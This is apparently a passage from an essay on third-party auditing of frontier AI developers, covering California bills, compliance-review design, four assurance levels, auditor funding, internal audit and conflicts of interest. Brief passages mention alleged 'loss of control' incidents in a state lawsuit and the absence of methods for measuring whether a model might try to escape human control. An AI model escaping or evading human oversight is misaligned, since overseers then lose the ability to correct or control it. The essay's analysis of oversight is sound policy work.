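An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Two bills introduced in 2025 were more concerned with who the auditors are. (Illinois SB 315, another state measure, is not part of this comparison.)

SB 813, in its early 2025 form, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage that its model caused. Unlike a voluntary accord, this would have given developers a good reason to seek certification. But if several organisations had offered certificates, developers could have shopped for the most lenient one. The certificates' reliability would have depended on how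 willing the attorney general was to remove an organisation that certified unsafe models.

AB 1405 took a simpler approach. Auditors of AI systems would have to enrol with a state agency, and anyone could report an enrolled auditor's misconduct to it. Enrolment would not test competence or keep out dishonest firms. The complaints route is the useful part, because an employee who saw an auditor copy last year's results would at least know where to send the evidence.

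California can also use the courts. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported. These are allegations, but if the case proceeds, the state may be able to compel OpenAI to produce internal documents, which none of the assessors OpenAI invited can do.

### Compliance reviews and six choices

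In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Aidan Homewood and colleagues set out how to check a developer against its own promises. They expect such reviews to increase compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also acknowledge drawbacks, including the expense, damage to the company's reputation and a greater risk that secrets leak.

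The design of a review depends on six questions: who does it, what information they use, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect the developer's decisions, and when it takes place. To see why each one matters, suppose a developer's framework requires it to test every new model for hacking ability before employees start using it, but employees began using one model four days before the tests ended.

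- An accounting firm would be good at tracing who approved the model and when. A specialist in AI testing would be better at judging whether the tests were any good, so the best reviewer might be a team with both.
- The test report and the signed approval would look fine. Only the records of who used the model, or a conversation with an employee, would reveal the four days.
- The reviewer could call this a breach, because the rule says "before". If the choice is between grades of compliance, the reviewer could call it a minor lapse.
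- The public might see the full finding, a one-line conclusion or nothing.
- The developer might have to hold back its next model until it had fixed the approval process, or might only have to read the report.
- An annual review could uncover the lapse almost a year late. A review before each new model goes into use could prevent it.

Homewood and colleagues offer minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of each choice, so that a company can start small and is more likely to start at all. But a developer could choose the minimalist version of every choice and announce that it had passed an independent compliance review, and most readers would not know how limited the review had been.

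The reviewer would also have to clear a company that followed a weak framework.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, uses four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish reviews that sound alike but differ in depth. The levels indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. The last column below describes the difference in plain words.

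| Level | The audit | What a clean result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems with restricted access, close to the best current practice | The auditor found no problem in these systems with the time and material available |
| 2 | A broader audit of the organisation, with more internal information and less reliance on the developer's word | The developer's claims match its internal records |
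| 3 | Deeper and more sustained checking | A serious problem is unlikely to have stayed hidden |
| 4 | Continuous verification built to withstand deception | The claims hold even if the developer tried to cheat, which might be good enough for a treaty between rival countries |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 would need methods that do not yet exist.

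Suppose a developer is secretly training a second model. A Level 1 auditor who tests the declared model would have no reason to suspect this. A Level 2 auditor who reads the records of computing use would probably ask where the missing capacity went, unless somebody had falsified the records. To rule out falsification, a Level 4 auditor would need measurements that the developer could not alter, perhaps from the data centre's power supply or the chips.

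METR's work inside Anthropic looks closest to Level 2, because METR's staff can see most internal systems. OpenAI's first assessments probably fall between Levels 1 and 2, because access varies by assessor.

The levels are a real improvement on the word "independent", but they mostly describe the evidence an auditor can get. They do less to make the auditor report it. In the invented example in the first section, the weaker audit reported 17% of breaches. Suppose a deeper audit raises the chances that a breach is in scope and that the auditor obtains evidence of it to 0.9 each, but leaves the rest alone:

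0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.45

The audit now reports 45% of breaches. If the auditor also had less to lose from reporting them, and this raised the last figure from 0.7 to 0.9, the audit would report 58%.

### A market with very few clients

Neither design does much to lower F, the auditor's gain from pleasing the client in the inequality from the Gujarat section. Even for an unpaid specialist evaluator, F may include access to unreleased models, free computing power and its employees' chances of a well-paid job at the developer.

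F is also larger when an auditor has few clients. An audit team in Gujarat could have 15 plants as clients, but only six companies signed the accord. The table is based on the assumptions that every client is worth the same and that somebody independently rechecks a random 20% of audits.

| Clients per auditor | Income lost with one client | Chance of at least one backcheck |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7% | 96% |
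| 6 | 17% | 74% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |

An auditor with only two clients therefore loses more of its business if one leaves, and is less likely to face a backcheck. For the same 96% chance of at least one backcheck, each audit would need about an 80% chance of being rechecked. Rechecking so many audits is expensive, but it may be affordable with so few developers, especially if the second team repeats only the most important tests.

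Assigning auditors at random, which helped to cut false reports in Gujarat, also requires enough auditors to choose from. Suppose there are five qualified firms, and each has a 50% chance of having other business with a given developer that rules it out as auditor. There is about a 19% chance (6 ÷ 32) that fewer than two firms remain, which is too few for a random choice. With 20 firms, this would almost never happen.

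The shortage of auditors also makes it harder to punish them, as it does with the Big Four, because banning one of five could leave some developers without an auditor.

Apollo's assessment of OpenAI needs six people for four months, or 24 person-months. One assessment of that size each year at all six signatories would occupy 12 people full time. Even with backchecks and several subjects per company, the total might be well under 100. Finding qualified people is more likely to be the obstacle than money, because the auditors must understand how companies train the largest models, and many of the people who do already work for those companies.

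A scheme could help by paying to train new auditors and by requiring audit staff to wait before taking a job at a developer they had audited. But long waits would discourage good candidates, which would make any shortage of auditors worse.

### Developer payment, a pool or a levy

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." Most of the evaluators are small nonprofits, so they would need other funding if developers did not pay for their work.

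There is a decent case for letting each developer pay its own auditor. Developers create the risk, have the money and can start without waiting for a new law. Companies pay for their own financial audits, often with good results. But financial auditing also has public inspectors, legal liability and independent audit committees. Of these safeguards, the accord includes only a promise of independent audit committees.

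A common fund would break the link between a developer's payment and its auditor's report. Suppose each of the six signatories paid $10 million a year into the fund, and an independent board used the $60 million to assign and pay auditors. An auditor that criticised one developer would still get its next assignment. But if the fund were voluntary, a developer could leave after a bad report, and the board would know in advance that it could lose $10 million this way. The problem would be worse if the richest company paid half the total.

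Developers could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, with no refund if they leave. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would be better because no company could leave. It would need a law, but the signatories accepted in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

An auditor paid from a pooled fund may still need the developer's permission to enter the building, so the fund's board or the law would have to guarantee access as well as pay.

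Government could also pay for and do the checking, as the Commission can, but that creates its own risk of political pressure. In November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. An administration could use such an arrangement to soften a finding about developers it was friendly with, or to punish a company it disliked.

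### Internal auditors

The accord's second layer gives an internal team some of the work of an internal audit department, which most large companies already have for their finances. Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of its senior managers and report directly to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that internal auditors could find weaknesses in how a developer manages risk, give directors a more accurate picture, and be a contact point for whistleblowers.

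Internal auditors are at the company all year, know its systems and have fewer problems with confidentiality than external auditors. An external auditor with limited time can use their work to decide where to look. Internal auditors could also hear from employees who are afraid to speak to outsiders, a serious concern at OpenAI since the autumn's dismissals.

The weakness of internal auditors is that the company employs them. To protect them, the board committee rather than the chief executive should appoint the head of internal audit, set the budget and approve any dismissal. The accord includes none of these protections. It also makes the internal team responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed. If the team designs the repairs itself, it will later be checking its own work, as TÜV SÜD was at Brumadinho.

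The EU code is a little more specific. It calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to be responsible for assurance, with support from an internal audit department or equivalent. An internal auditor cannot replace an external one in either system, because outsiders cannot tell whether the board listened to the internal auditor.

### Security and secrecy

Developers have serious reasons for limiting auditors' access. A stolen model could be more dangerous than anything an audit prevents, and a report on how a model helps with biological weapons could help somebody build such a weapon. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. Competitors would also like to know how a rival trains its models.

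These are better reasons to limit what auditors can take away or publish than to limit what they can see. An auditor can work on the company's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, and leave with only notes that the company has checked for secrets. The added risk is fairly small. If 1,000 employees can already see the material, six auditors increase the number of people with access by 0.6%.

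The harder problem is who decides whether a restriction is justified. According to Mother Jones, Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Any of these can be a good reason or an excuse. A neutral person with security clearance could review disputed material and decide. At the least, an auditor should be free to report what the company refused to show and how the refusal affected the conclusions.

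### Is it pseudoscience?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland. Some evaluators share part of his concern, though the word is too strong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than it can yet support. Developers do not make standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, still sees a valuable role for outsiders.

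The objection is strongest against a single number or verdict on the chance of catastrophe. Two competent evaluators could disagree widely about the same evidence, and no backcheck could show which of them was right. An auditor who signs a statement that a model is "safe" is therefore claiming more than anyone knows how to establish.

But much of an auditor's work does not depend on a mature science of AI risk. An auditor can compare dates to check whether a developer ran a promised test before releasing a model, and a network engineer can check whether an "isolated" test environment had an internet connection. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey, described in the previous section, required only ordinary knowledge of how to write survey questions. A sensible audit would separate these checks from forecasts and give a firm conclusion only on the checks.

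Cotra proposes that developers publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it. This would do more to answer Sacks than another confidential opinion. It would also reduce the damage from a biased auditor, since other people could check the reasoning.

### Friends, housemates and effective altruism

Some critics worry more about who the evaluators are than about their methods. Eastland reports that safety evaluators' ties to the effective altruism movement had threatened to make outside evaluation unacceptable to Trump. The movement's followers try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI a threat to human survival.

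The Blaze, a conservative outlet, repeats the *New York Post*'s reporting on several of these ties and concludes that METR is not really independent. METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who used to work and live with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, was close to the movement as a student.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, reaches the same conclusion on non-political grounds. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

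An evaluator who believes that AI may kill everyone might exaggerate a danger, while one who is friends with the developer's staff might play it down. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised the evidence at length. That doesn't fit either bias very well, though a single review is only weak evidence.

It would be more practical to keep people with close personal ties to a developer off that developer's audit, and to use evaluators with different backgrounds, than to exclude everyone with ties to the movement. Accountants already do much of this. A broader exclusion would work poorly while qualified people are so scarce, and beliefs are not a conflict of interest in the way that a shared home or a large shareholding is.

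### Should accredited firms do the work?

Avani Desai, chief executive of the auditing firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord's "giant loophole" is that it does not define a qualified, independent assessor. She says two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest before the work begins, clear statements of what the audit left out, and independent review of the assessors. Accreditation could be part of this where appropriate.

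Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses, so it would benefit if developers had to buy them. It also certified Anthropic under ISO 42001. She may still be right, because most of the new AI evaluators have no outside body that checks their independence or hears complaints about them.

Still, RINA was accredited when it certified the factory in Karachi, and that did not prevent a subcontractor from doing the visits. Accreditation bodies would also need assessors who understand the subject, and would have to recruit them from the same small group as everyone else. If they accredited firms mainly for good paperwork, a developer could get an impressive certificate from auditors who would not recognise a dangerous model.

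Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance firms have all the skills needed. Evaluators understand how models behave, and assurance firms know how to test controls and weigh evidence. She points to a joint offering by the AICPA and AIUC that combines SOC 2 examinations with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A mixed team could work well for the accord too, with METR or Apollo testing the models and an accounting firm checking dates, approvals and records. The developer would still choose and pay both unless a pool, a levy or a regulator replaced that arrangement.
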